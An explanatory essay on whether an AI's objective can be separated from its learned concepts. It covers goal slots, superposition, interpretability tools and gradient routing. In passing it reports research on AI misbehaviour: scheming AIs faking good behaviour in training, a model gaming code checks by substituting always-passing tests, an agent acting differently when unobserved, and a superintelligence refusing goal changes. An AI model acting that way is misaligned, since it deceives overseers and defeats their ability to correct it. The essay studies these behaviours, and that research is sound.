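# Goals defined over learned concepts: why separating an AI's objective from its knowledge has limits

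## What is a goal defined over learned concepts?

A goal defined over learned concepts is an objective whose terms refer to categories that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acquired in training, rather than categories its designers wrote down. An instruction such as "keep the patients healthy" only works if the system has some way to represent patients and health. In older software, a programmer defined both concepts. Many newer systems use a neural network, which contains a large number of adjustable values that a training procedure tunes on examples. These systems form their concepts of patient and health during that tuning, without anyone choosing them.

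AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They often treat a system's objective and its knowledge as separate, so that an engineer could in principle change one without changing the other.

The ordinary notion of a goal encourages us to separate an AI's objective from its knowledge. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) write that goals guide behaviour rationally and combine with other mental contents, including new facts. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching helps. Her goal is the same, but it combines with a new belief to change her behaviour. Psychologists look for the same pattern in animals. If they move the water in a maze and a rat with little training stops going to the old spot, they infer that it had a goal and was not running on habit. In *Math for AI Safety*,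 Levine (2026) separates goals from knowledge using the example of a delivery drone, which can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. A friendly goal is not enough to make the drone safe, because if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

### The basic terms

A *world model* is the part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what will follow from the agent's actions. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he cannot hear them. In Levine's mathematical version, a world model consists of a rule for which states of the world produce which observations and a rule for how actions change the state.

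A *goal function* scores the descriptions that a world model produces. For example, Hibbard wants his dogs to be happy and judges that they are reasonably happy now. He can't see or hear them, so he is scoring the scene in his mental model.

An *ontology* is the set of concepts a world model uses to sort what exists. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives an example from chess. A player looks at a shaped piece of wood and sees a pawn, with everything a pawn may do, while someone who has never encountered chess sees only a shaped piece of wood.

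A *learned concept* is a category that a system acquires in training rather than one its designers specify. A toddler who has met three dogs and calls a fox a "dog" has a learned concept. It works well in the house where she learned it, but it doesn't cover exactly the same animals as her parents' concept.

An AI's goals depend on its ontology. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that a machine that maximises paperclips must have a world model that contains paperclips. The essay adds that nobody understands well what it would take for a model to represent paperclips at all, let alone to keep representing them as the model changes.

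The *knowing–caring distinction* is between knowing what people value and caring about it. *alignment is proven tractable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical child who asks a language model where to find the farm that their dog went to. The model correctly infers that it should send the child to their parents, so it has understood what the question means and what the adults would want. A cruel adult would have understood this just as well. According to the post, current language models understand human wishes well, but loading values into a system is a separate task. The distinction seems less simple, however, because caring also requires concepts.

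### Three ways to give a machine a goal

In a classic chess program, the programmer specifies the possible states, which are board positions, and defines the goal, checkmate, as a property of those states. The program then searches for moves that lead to checkmate. Classical planning systems work this way in general. Abel and Ho note that the goal amounts to a predicate on states, a test that each state passes or fails. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the programmer as looking at the ontology and assigning values to its states "by hand". This requires the programmer to understand the ontology, which is usually possible if they designed it but may not be if an agent learned it from experience.

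Nobody can write out the states of a hospital or a harbour, so a designer working outside games like chess needs another way to define the goal. One option is to define it over the machine's raw inputs, for instance by having the machine maximize a reward signal. De Blanc objects that such a signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders want. Hibbard reports a more serious problem from Ring and Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent using the box gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while its average reward without the box is below 1, so once it is confident enough that the box exists, it uses the box and stops attending to the world.

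Hibbard's remedy is a separate goal module that reads a learned world model. The agent first infers from its experience the most probable model of its environment, and then computes utility from the states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over all z

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, q is the model it has inferred, and z is one possible history of the hidden states inside the model. The formula is a weighted average. Suppose that the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the dogs are content, and that the goal function gives 1 for contentment and 0 for misery. The situation is then worth 0.9. The two kinds of ingredient are easy to tell apart: the probabilities come from what the agent knows and the scores from what it wants. (The small q on the goal function is there because it scores the states of that model.)

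The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned the model that the goal refers to. Hibbard proposes writing specifications that the agent later matches to structures in the model it learns. A specification of a person might include a name and address, a physical description and some photographs. If the match fails, the agent either fails too or keeps searching. Hibbard acknowledges that the approach depends on assumptions about the environment and that he supports it with two worked examples, not a general proof. It is still the clearest case of a goal that is kept separate from the agent's knowledge but refers to things the agent has learned.

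Most current AI is built differently. A language model is one large network, and training adjusts its weights together without anyone marking some of them as the goal. Reinforcement learning uses an explicit objective, a reward that grades the system's actions, but the reward is part of the training process rather than the trained system. Levine warns that a trained system often does not adopt that reward as its own objective, especially in environments unlike the one it trained in. We can't identify the system's goal just by watching it either, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a world model. For example, a man who walks past a bakery may dislike bread, or he may not know that the shop sells it.

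### The "goal slot" and its critics

People who reason about future AI often imagine the single network as if it were laid out like Hibbard's agent. Carlsmith (2023) names the two parts in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. A "goal slot" holds the objective, and a "goal-pursuing engine" comprises the world model, the capacity for means–end reasoning and other abilities. In the section on *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, he observes that comparisons between scheming and well-behaved systems generally hold the engine roughly constant and vary what fills the slot. On this picture, training can redirect the engine by rewriting the slot, without changing the engine itself.

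Carlsmith uses this split between goal and engine, but he calls it a very open question how far the structure of a trained network will reflect it. A mind with "clean" goal-directedness would separate into these two parts. A "messy" one would be a mix of local heuristics, impulses and desires that are hard to sort into goals, beliefs and skills. He places humans somewhere in between, and illustrates the messiness with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages for animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. They are equally clever and strong, but Fred will probably do the job better because pity and disgust will interfere with Bob's work. Bob's compassion is tied to both his values and his abilities. If AI systems resemble Bob, a small adjustment to a network could not replace its goal without disrupting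 the rest.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and argue that we shouldn't expect training to produce a goal slot at all. They argue that such a design would be inefficient, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules, and because an engine that could serve any goal would have to carry knowledge that its present goal never uses. They also argue, on philosophical grounds, that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour, and that there need be no further fact inside the machine about what it "really" wants.

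The argument from cost is some evidence against a separate slot for the goal, but it doesn't rule one out. Evolution also shaped animals as wholes, yet they developed distinct organs such as hearts and livers. A network trained as a whole may also develop distinct parts.

Belrose and Pope use the example of a hospital planner to show that an inner goal would be irrelevant even if it existed. The planner asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, passes each to a classifier that estimates the odds of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The planner's goal could be described as avoiding lawsuits, but they argue that if it searches through enough plans, it will settle on something like telling the staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. This is an odd example to use against goal slots, since the planner has one in the classifier,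 a separate part whose only job is to score plans. The example does show that the slot's label is a poor guide to the system's behavior, because the winning plan depends on the features that the classifier has learned to associate with lawsuits.

Nate Soares thinks the alignment problem is very hard, but he has said that he does not assume an AI will have a goal slot. He expects the first minds that people build to be a mess of interconnected kludges with no separate goal. He thinks builders who are only trying to make a mind that works are very unlikely to achieve a stable goal slot. He guesses that a fully developed superintelligence would have reorganized itself to have a clean goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

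*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the notion of a goal itself, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by probing a system's internal states. *On Goal-Models* keeps goals but drops the scoring function. It proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. An architect imagining a cathedral has a sense of how the parts should fit together, but may be unable to grade every possible building. The author calls the idea inchoate, and it may well suit human ambitions better than a utility function does. Goals of this kind still depend on concepts, because the architect needs the concept of a cathedral.

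So the goal slot may be a poor description of existing networks. But it is the most favourable case for anyone who hopes to keep goals and knowledge apart, so it is worth imagining a machine that has exactly such a slot.

### The harbour agent

A port authority installs an AI agent to protect the animals in its harbour. The agent has cameras, sonar, a small boat and control of the lock gates. Its world model comes from training on underwater footage. Without being given a definition of a fish, it learned a category that covers streamlined, finned animals that live in the water, including dolphins, which are mammals.

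The engineers wrote the goal, which is to save as many fish as possible, separately from the world model. The goal function takes the world model's description of the harbour and returns the number of fish that survive.

A jammed gate traps forty mackerel and three dolphins in a basin that is losing water. The agent's world model represents them as forty-three fish in danger. A plan that frees every animal scores 43, and a plan that frees only the mackerel scores 40. The harbour master, who uses the word "fish" as biologists do, would give both plans 40. The agent may correctly predict how fast dolphins swim and how often they come up to breathe, but it stores this knowledge under "fish". The goal function contains no mistake about dolphins because it does not mention them.

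Suppose also that the engineers put the goal function on one chip and the world model on another. No neuron serves both, so superposition (a network's storage of more features than it has neurons) can't cause interference between them. An engineer can replace the goal chip with one that counts seals and leave the agent's knowledge of the harbour unchanged. It is less clear whether an engineer could change the knowledge without affecting the goal, so the two may not be independent even when they are stored separately.

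## Does mixing inside neurons make goals and knowledge inseparable?

The harbour agent keeps its goal on a separate chip. The neuron-mixing objection starts from the fact that a network has no such chip if it learns everything in one training run. The same neurons and weights carry both its goal and its knowledge, so an engineer can't single out any part as the goal.

There is good evidence that many neurons mix unrelated things. A neuron combines numbers from earlier units into a single number, its activation, and passes that on. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks behave like this, but many others respond to several unrelated things, and in large language models the single-property neurons seem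 to be rare. Larger parts of a network are not much tidier. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) examined a small language model's attention heads, the units that move information from one word to another, and found that the computations they could identify usually spread across several heads.

Suppose the harbour agent were one network of this kind. An engineer who switched off a neuron involved in counting fish might also ruin the agent's estimate of the water level. Retraining the agent to count seals would alter weights that it also uses to steer the boat. The strongest form of the objection is that the network contains no separate goal to find or extract.

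### Two quantities in two neurons

Some mixtures are easy to undo, however. Imagine that the agent has only two neurons and has to store two numbers in them. One is *g*, the value it puts on each fish saved, and the other is *k*, its estimate of the water level in metres. The neurons hold:

n1 = g + k

n2 = g − k

Both neurons respond to both quantities. If g is 3 and k is 1, the neurons read 4 and 2. An engineer who sets the first neuron to zero damages the goal and the knowledge together, just as the objection predicts. But adding or subtracting the two equations recovers the original numbers:

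g = (n1 + n2) / 2

k = (n1 − n2) / 2

The engineer can now raise n1 by 1 and lower n2 by 1. The neurons are then 5 and 1, so g stays at 3 and k rises from 1 to 2. The agent's belief about the water has changed, but it values fish as before. She can change the goal alone by raising both neurons by the same amount.

Her first attempt failed because she worked in the wrong *basis*, the set of directions used to describe a point. When someone walks along a quay that runs north-east, their north and east coordinates both change with every step. If a surveyor instead measures distance along the quay and distance from it, only the first number changes, though the path is the same.

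The same calculation works for millions of neurons if the mixing is linear and the neurons hold enough independent combinations. If both neurons held g + k, nobody could recover either number. The calculation also works for weights. A connection of strength 5 may combine 3 for one computation and 2 for another, and an engineer who knows this can subtract the 2. So goals and knowledge aren't necessarily inseparable just because they share neurons.

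### More features than neurons

Real networks probably don't have enough neurons for this calculation. A *feature* is a property that a network represents, such as the presence of a fin, and researchers usually think of each feature as a direction in the space of neuron activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network with more features than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature. Some neurons therefore have to respond to several features, which is called superposition. The algebra above then no longer works, because with three features and only two neurons there are too few equations to solve for the unknowns.

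Recovery is still possible if the features are *sparse*, meaning that most of them are absent most of the time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses the example of three colours stored in two dimensions. Suppose a network spaces the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, and reads each colour by measuring how far the activation points along its direction. Red alone at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. Many networks pass such readings through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the two false readings. If red and green appear together at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three appear at that strength, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

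Elhage and colleagues watched small networks learn this strategy. They trained the networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

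They explain these results as a trade-off between two terms. In a network without a ReLU, the error behaves like

L ~ Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the direction for feature i, I_i is its importance, and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term shrinks when the network represents a feature at full length. The second is interference, which grows when two directions overlap. Without a ReLU, it is never worth storing more features than there are dimensions. With one, negative overlap costs nothing as long as only one feature is active, so crowding starts to pay. High-dimensional spaces also have a lot of room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

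When an engineer edits such a network by pushing the activation along one feature's direction, she also shifts the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with it, in proportion to the overlap. A ReLU may filter out the small errors. In a crowded network, she can therefore change a belief with little effect on the goal, but the size of that effect depends on how many other features are active at the time.

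Training might keep a goal more separate from other features than it keeps most facts. Features that are mostly absent rarely interfere with each other when they share neurons, but an agent's goal is always in force, so a goal feature would constantly interfere with anything that shared its neurons. In the toy networks, important features that were always present got dimensions of their own. Applying this to goals is a guess, because these experiments made all five features equally sparse, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

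### Finding the right directions

The engineer with two neurons could separate g from k because she already knew the formula for the mixing, but with a real network, someone has to discover that formula.

Machine learning researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each factor has its own component, which can change while the others stay fixed. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins et al., 2018) defines this precisely in terms of the ways a scene can change, such as an object moving sideways or changing colour. A representation is disentangled if it splits into subspaces so that each kind of change affects only its own subspace. The definition doesn't require a subspace to line up with a neuron, so the two-neuron agent qualifies. It was meant for properties of scenes, however, and treating a goal as one more factor extends it.

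Locatello and colleagues (2019) then proved, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that no method can learn such a representation from raw data alone. A method also needs either supervision (some labels or hints about the factors) or built-in assumptions about the model and the data. The two-neuron agent shows why. Suppose g and k vary independently and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. Then n1 and n2, divided by √2, are also independent and follow that same curve. Someone who sees only the data cannot tell which pair separates the goal from the water level and which mixes them. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled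 models without labels.

The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions, and the most popular of these, the *sparse autoencoder*, assumes sparsity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the network being studied. It learns a long list of directions and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find directions for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal language, and have applied them to models as large as GPT-4.

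In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. A similar design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even though it reconstructed the activations fairly well. When the researchers made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real networks, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three designs between 7 and 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. If this holds for real networks, an engineer would have the most trouble finding the parts of a goal that matter only in rare situations, such as what the harbour agent does when nobody is watching the gates.

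Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they held some components at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. A good score on an editing test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a related result by Paulo and Belrose, who trained the same autoencoder from different random starts and found that the runs shared only about 30 percent of their features. This closely resembles the ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues proved, in which many descriptions fit the same data.

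### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders describe what a network represents at a given moment. The neuron-mixing objection also concerns the weights, which do the computing, and *parameter decomposition* addresses these directly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes how to write a network's weights as a sum of components, each as simple as possible, so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. A component can span many neurons and make up a small share of each weight, as 2 is part of 5 in the sum 2 + 3.

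Bushnaq and colleagues applied a newer version to a whole but tiny language model, with 67 million parameters and four layers. They found about 10,000 active components, of which the model used about 205 at each position in a text. Many have recognisable functions. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Doubling or quadrupling the number of components available to the method did not increase the number it found. This is encouraging, because larger sparse autoencoders tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. As a proof of concept, the team also hand-edited the part of the model that predicts emotions.

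The decomposition is far from exact. With every component switched on, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 82 percent of its training. With only the components marked as important for each input, it does about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 percent. The researchers also searched for the most damaging ways to remove components marked as unimportant. A 20-step search found removals that did moderate damage, and a 160-step search found removals that wrecked the model's predictions. The researchers argue that a faithful decomposition need not survive every such attack, but an engineer could not yet delete a component marked as irrelevant to the goal and be sure that the goal was unaffected. A small text predictor is also an unlikely place to find a goal, since the goal-related weights found so far come mostly from game-playing agents.

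### Separating during training

The other way past the theorem is to supply supervision. Engineers could decide in advance where a network will learn something, instead of searching for it afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing one step of ordinary training. After each example, training computes the *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this gradient by a mask that depends on the example. The parts of the network where the mask is zero learn nothing from that example.

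In a simple demonstration, researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. During training, images of the digits 0 to 4 could shape only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16. A separate decoder given only the last 16 numbers could redraw the digits 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

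Researchers routed a single word, "California", to one number in the internal state of a language model with 303 million parameters. Other words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became aligned with that number. The researchers call this *absorption*. Once one region of the network has features that help with a topic, related examples use them, which reduces the pressure to learn the same features elsewhere. Absorption matters in practice because nobody can label every relevant example.

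The method's main use so far has been to remove dangerous knowledge. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small block of neurons and then deleted the block. At first this hurt the model as much on ordinary web text as on biology. They repaired the model with a little general training, then tried to restore the virology knowledge by retraining on two examples. The error on virology texts stayed 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text, so the method did separate virology from other knowledge, but not very cleanly.

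Later versions separate knowledge more cleanly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. After they deleted these, the model had to train on another 92 million words and word fragments to relearn biology, compared with only 13 million for a model that had "unlearned" it by a standard method. Confining biology this way made training about 5 or 6 percent less efficient. In smaller models, they also found that less unlabelled material leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew.

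Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a single model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An operator can switch each one on or off. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject.

These experiments all separate one body of knowledge from another, but two others come closer to separating goals. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk around a small grid containing a diamond, which they wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they didn't. The reward distinguished between the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ones otherwise. With gradient routing,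 the researchers sent training updates from diamond episodes to one module and from ghost episodes to another, then turned the ghost module off. With 5 percent oversight, the resulting agent did about as well as agents trained by rival methods with six times as much. But each module received the full picture of the grid and could learn its own way of getting around. The experiment therefore separated two destinations, each together with some skill at reaching it, rather than a goal from the knowledge that serves it.

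In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend. They gave a model with 8 billion parameters arithmetic puzzles and asked it to return each solution with a program to check it. The model could cheat by substituting a check that always passes, and a monitor detected this trick but no others. When the researchers penalised the trick, the model switched to a different one on about 26 percent of the puzzles. In another approach, they left the reward unchanged but let the flagged attempts change only one set of newly added neurons. The model used the trick on up to 38 percent of puzzles during training. After the researchers deleted those neurons, it hardly cheated at all and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles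 than it had at the start.

This looks like removing a bad motive and keeping the skill, but it may be something else. In a further experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers explicitly told the model to cheat on coding tasks. It never did, while both an untrained model and one trained only on honest examples cheated on roughly 30 percent of them. Manual checks showed that it didn't even try. The deleted neurons may have held an inclination to cheat, or they may have held the knowledge of how to do it. A model that had lost only the inclination might well have cheated when told to. (The researchers ran each method only once here, so the exact numbers may not hold up.)

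Deletion can also remove things the engineers wanted to keep. Ward and colleagues report that their method often does worse on the intended task than penalising bad behaviour does, possibly because some useful skills end up in the neurons it deletes. Roland and colleagues warn that when two capabilities overlap substantially, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. This part of the neuron-mixing objection still holds after the two-neuron calculation, because a change of basis can't separate two tasks that rely on the same feature, even though it can separate two quantities that share neurons. For example, making a vaccine and making a biological weapon can both require knowing how a virus enters a cell.

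If researchers solved all of these problems, an engineer could edit the harbour agent's goal and knowledge separately, as if they were still stored on two chips, even if the agent were one tangled network. She could swap its goal, or correct its estimate of the water level without changing the value it puts on each animal. But the fish counter would still depend on what the agent classed as a fish.

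## Why does the goal still depend on knowledge after perfect disentanglement?

Suppose that engineers have answered the neuron-mixing objection completely. They have found every direction, taken the weights apart, and put the harbour agent's goal and its knowledge on two chips that share no parameter. The concept-dependence argument starts from here:

1. The goal function u scores descriptions written in the agent's concepts, such as "ten fish survive".
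2. The concept map φ produces those descriptions. It takes a situation w in the world and returns φ(w), and the agent learned it in training.
3. The scores that the agent gives to situations in the world therefore come from both parts together: U(w) = u(φ(w)). U is the agent's *effective goal*, because it determines which situations the agent tries to bring about.
4. If someone replaces φ with a different map φ′ and leaves u alone, the effective goal becomes u(φ′(w)). It differs from the old one wherever u scores the new description differently.

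None of these steps mentions neurons or weights, so a cleaner separation between u and φ doesn't weaken any of them.

### The premises

The first premise holds because the agent's goal can only be written in the concepts of its model. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy, gives the example of a program that analyses gene sequences. The program needs to know about base pairs and the laws they follow, and an instruction to analyse a sequence has to use those same terms. Pärnpuu concludes that when the model's categories change, the goal must also change to have the same effect in the world.

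*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar claim about people. We value things like trees, cars and other people, which we infer from what we see and hear. Someone could even value the happiness of ghosts, although nothing outside their own model of the world corresponds to a ghost. According to the essay, we also want other people to be happy, not just to look happy to us. The harbour agent's goal is presumably also about real animals rather than its own descriptions of them. This is consistent with the argument, because U scores the actual situation w, and φ determines which of the real animals count.

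So φ is different from the agent's eyesight. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make this distinction in their mathematical model of a person who evaluates an AI's work. An *ontology* gives the strength of each feature the work actually has, and a *feature belief function* gives the strengths the person believes it has. If a reviewer overlooks a security hole in some code, her belief is wrong, but she still has the concept and still dislikes security holes. Similarly, if mud covers the harbour agent's camera and the agent misses a tuna, φ doesn't change. Classifying dolphins as fish is a different kind of mistake, because the agent would still make it with a perfect camera.

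Lang and Forré's formula for what the evaluator cares about has the same form as u(φ(w)). It multiplies the strength of each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a child called Alice gives a weight of 2 to non-linear storytelling and −1 to moral lessons. A story with strengths of 3 and 2 on these features, and none of the others she cares about, scores 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. If Alice's idea of a moral lesson broadens so that the same story has a strength of 5 on that feature, its score falls to 1, even though she dislikes moral lessons no more than before.

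The argument doesn't apply to every goal. De Blanc points out that an agent's possible sequences of inputs stay the same when the agent replaces its ontology, so the first premise doesn't hold for a goal defined on raw inputs. It also doesn't hold for the goal of a classic chess program, because the programmers fixed the concept of checkmate.

Some changes in the agent's concepts do not matter. If the harbour agent learns to divide boats into ferries and trawlers, it will count the same number of fish. However, a goal can rely on more concepts than its wording suggests. The harbour agent counts fish that survive, so it also needs a concept of survival. If it starts classifying cold-stunned fish as dead, it will stop rescuing them.

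Some researchers make the goal part of the model. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents that use a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. Utility is one of these variables, and the equations determine its value from the background conditions. The same conditions can therefore have a different utility under a different model. The harbour agent's goal function is separate from its model, but its effective goal still depends on the model.

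### A choice that flips

Suppose another gate jams and the harbour agent has time for only one of two plans. Plan A would save 10 tuna, while Plan B would save 4 tuna and 8 dolphins.

The agent still classes dolphins as fish, so it scores plan A at 10 and plan B at 12, and chooses B. Then an engineer corrects the concept. Plan A still scores 10, but plan B now scores 4, so the agent chooses A. The goal chip hasn't changed, and neither have the agent's predictions about which animals will live under each plan. The only change is that the agent no longer classes eight dolphins as fish, and those dolphins will die as a result.

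The harbour master may have wanted exactly this correction. We could call it a change of goal or a better way of carrying out the old one, but the effective goal has changed either way. Perfect disentanglement doesn't prevent the flip. If anything, it makes the flip cleaner, because in a tangled network the same edit might also have disturbed the fish counter or the agent's estimate of the water level.

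A change like this is easy to overlook because the scoring rule looks the same. Pärnpuu imagines a program that aims to write text like people's but represents only letters, and then learns about punctuation. Before, "You know what this is?" and "You know what, this is…" were the same string of letters, so the program had to give them the same score. Now it can prefer one to the other, so its effective goal has changed. Pärnpuu argues that the program can go on evaluating its success in the same way, by similarity to human writing, and that only its rate of success needs to change, but this is true only of u.

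Learning can change an AI's concepts without any engineer being involved. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview about AI safety, suggests that a gain in capability can be seen as a change in the system's world model, presumably for the better. According to the interview, things will go badly wrong if the world model changes while the goal keeps its original definition. In the harbour example, they go wrong only for someone who cares about dolphins. The argument shows that better concepts can change the effective goal, but not that the change will be for the worse.

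### Which edits are harmless?

Some edits to φ change the agent's scores without changing any of its choices. Suppose the new map counts every fish twice. All the scores double, and the agent prefers the same plans as before. If the map also counts a fish painted on the harbour wall as a live one, every score rises by the same amount, and the agent's choices still don't change.

These two changes are the only kinds that are always harmless for an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent weights the score of each possible outcome by its probability, as in Hibbard's formula. Its preferences among all possible gambles survive an edit exactly when

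u(φ′(w)) = a · u(φ(w)) + b, for every situation w,

where a is a positive number and b is any number. Mathematicians call this a *positive affine transformation*.

The edit can change which plan the agent prefers even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order. Suppose plan C is certain to save 6 tuna, while plan D has a 70 percent chance of saving 7 tuna and 3 dolphins and otherwise saves nothing. While the agent classes dolphins as fish, plan D is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the agent prefers it to plan C, which is worth 6. After the correction, plan D is worth only 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, so the agent prefers plan C. Both before and after the correction, the agent ranks saving 7 tuna and 3 dolphins first, saving 6 tuna second, and saving nothing last.

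The correction changed how much risk the agent will accept. Before the correction, it would gamble on plan D if the chance of success was above 6/10, or 60 percent. Afterwards, the chance has to be above 6/7, or about 86 percent. An edit preserves all of the agent's preferences only if it preserves every break-even point like this one. Each break-even point depends on the ratio of two differences between scores, and only a positive affine transformation preserves all of these ratios. Abel and Ho cite the classical version of this result, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which says that preferences over gambles determine a utility function only up to such a transformation.

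A few more edits are harmless if we consider only the gambles that an agent can take in a particular environment. Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour have identified these edits for agents that earn a reward at each step and follow a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution.

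*Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from s to s′ through action a:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it again if it returns. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who motivates herself by trying to beat yesterday's time. She also has to count it against herself when she gets slower, or the best way to collect the reward would be to improve and slip back repeatedly. When the adjustment has this form, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping adds the same constant to the total reward of every course of events that begins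 in the same state. This constant is the "+ b" of the affine condition, which potential shaping spreads out over time.

*Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose a pump sends trapped fish to the north basin or the south basin with equal probability, and the fish can't reach either basin any other way. If a new concept map counts two fish too many in the north and two too few in the south, the errors cancel on average and no policy becomes more attractive. But they cancel only because the two results are equally likely. If the pump starts to send the fish north 80 percent of the time, the same map adds 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 fish to the expected score each time the agent runs the pump. The agent may then run it when it has no other reason to.

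Potential shaping doesn't have this weakness. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that such shaping remains harmless when the workings of the environment change. An engineer who tests a concept edit in one harbour and sees no change in behaviour can't be sure that the edit is harmless. She would need to know whether the scores still satisfy the affine condition or only happen to cancel out in that harbour.

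### Relabelling and regrouping

When an edit changes the effective goal, an engineer can sometimes restore the goal by changing u to match, depending on whether the edit relabelled things or regrouped them.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 and its thermometer reads in Celsius. If someone swaps in a Fahrenheit thermometer, the heating won't come on until the house falls to about −7 °C. The swap only relabels the temperatures, because each one still has its own number, so the owner can restore the old behaviour by changing the setting to 68. In general, if φ′ renames each old description d as σ(d), and no two descriptions get the same new name, then a goal function that undoes the renaming and then applies the old goal will give every situation its old score.

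Now suppose that the new thermometer can report only "freezing" or "not freezing". No setting will keep the house at 20 °C, because 5 °C and 20 °C both get the description "not freezing". In general, a new goal function can restore the old effective goal exactly when φ′ never gives the same description to two situations that the old goal scored differently.

Correcting the harbour agent's concept splits one group into two, so the engineer can reverse the effect by rewriting u to count fish and dolphins together. Plans A and B then score 10 and 12 again. For goals that are weighted sums of features, Lang and Forré describe this with a *linear ontology translation*, which computes each old feature as a weighted sum of the new ones. The old count of "fish" is the number of fish plus the number of dolphins, so the old weight of 1 becomes a weight of 1 on each.

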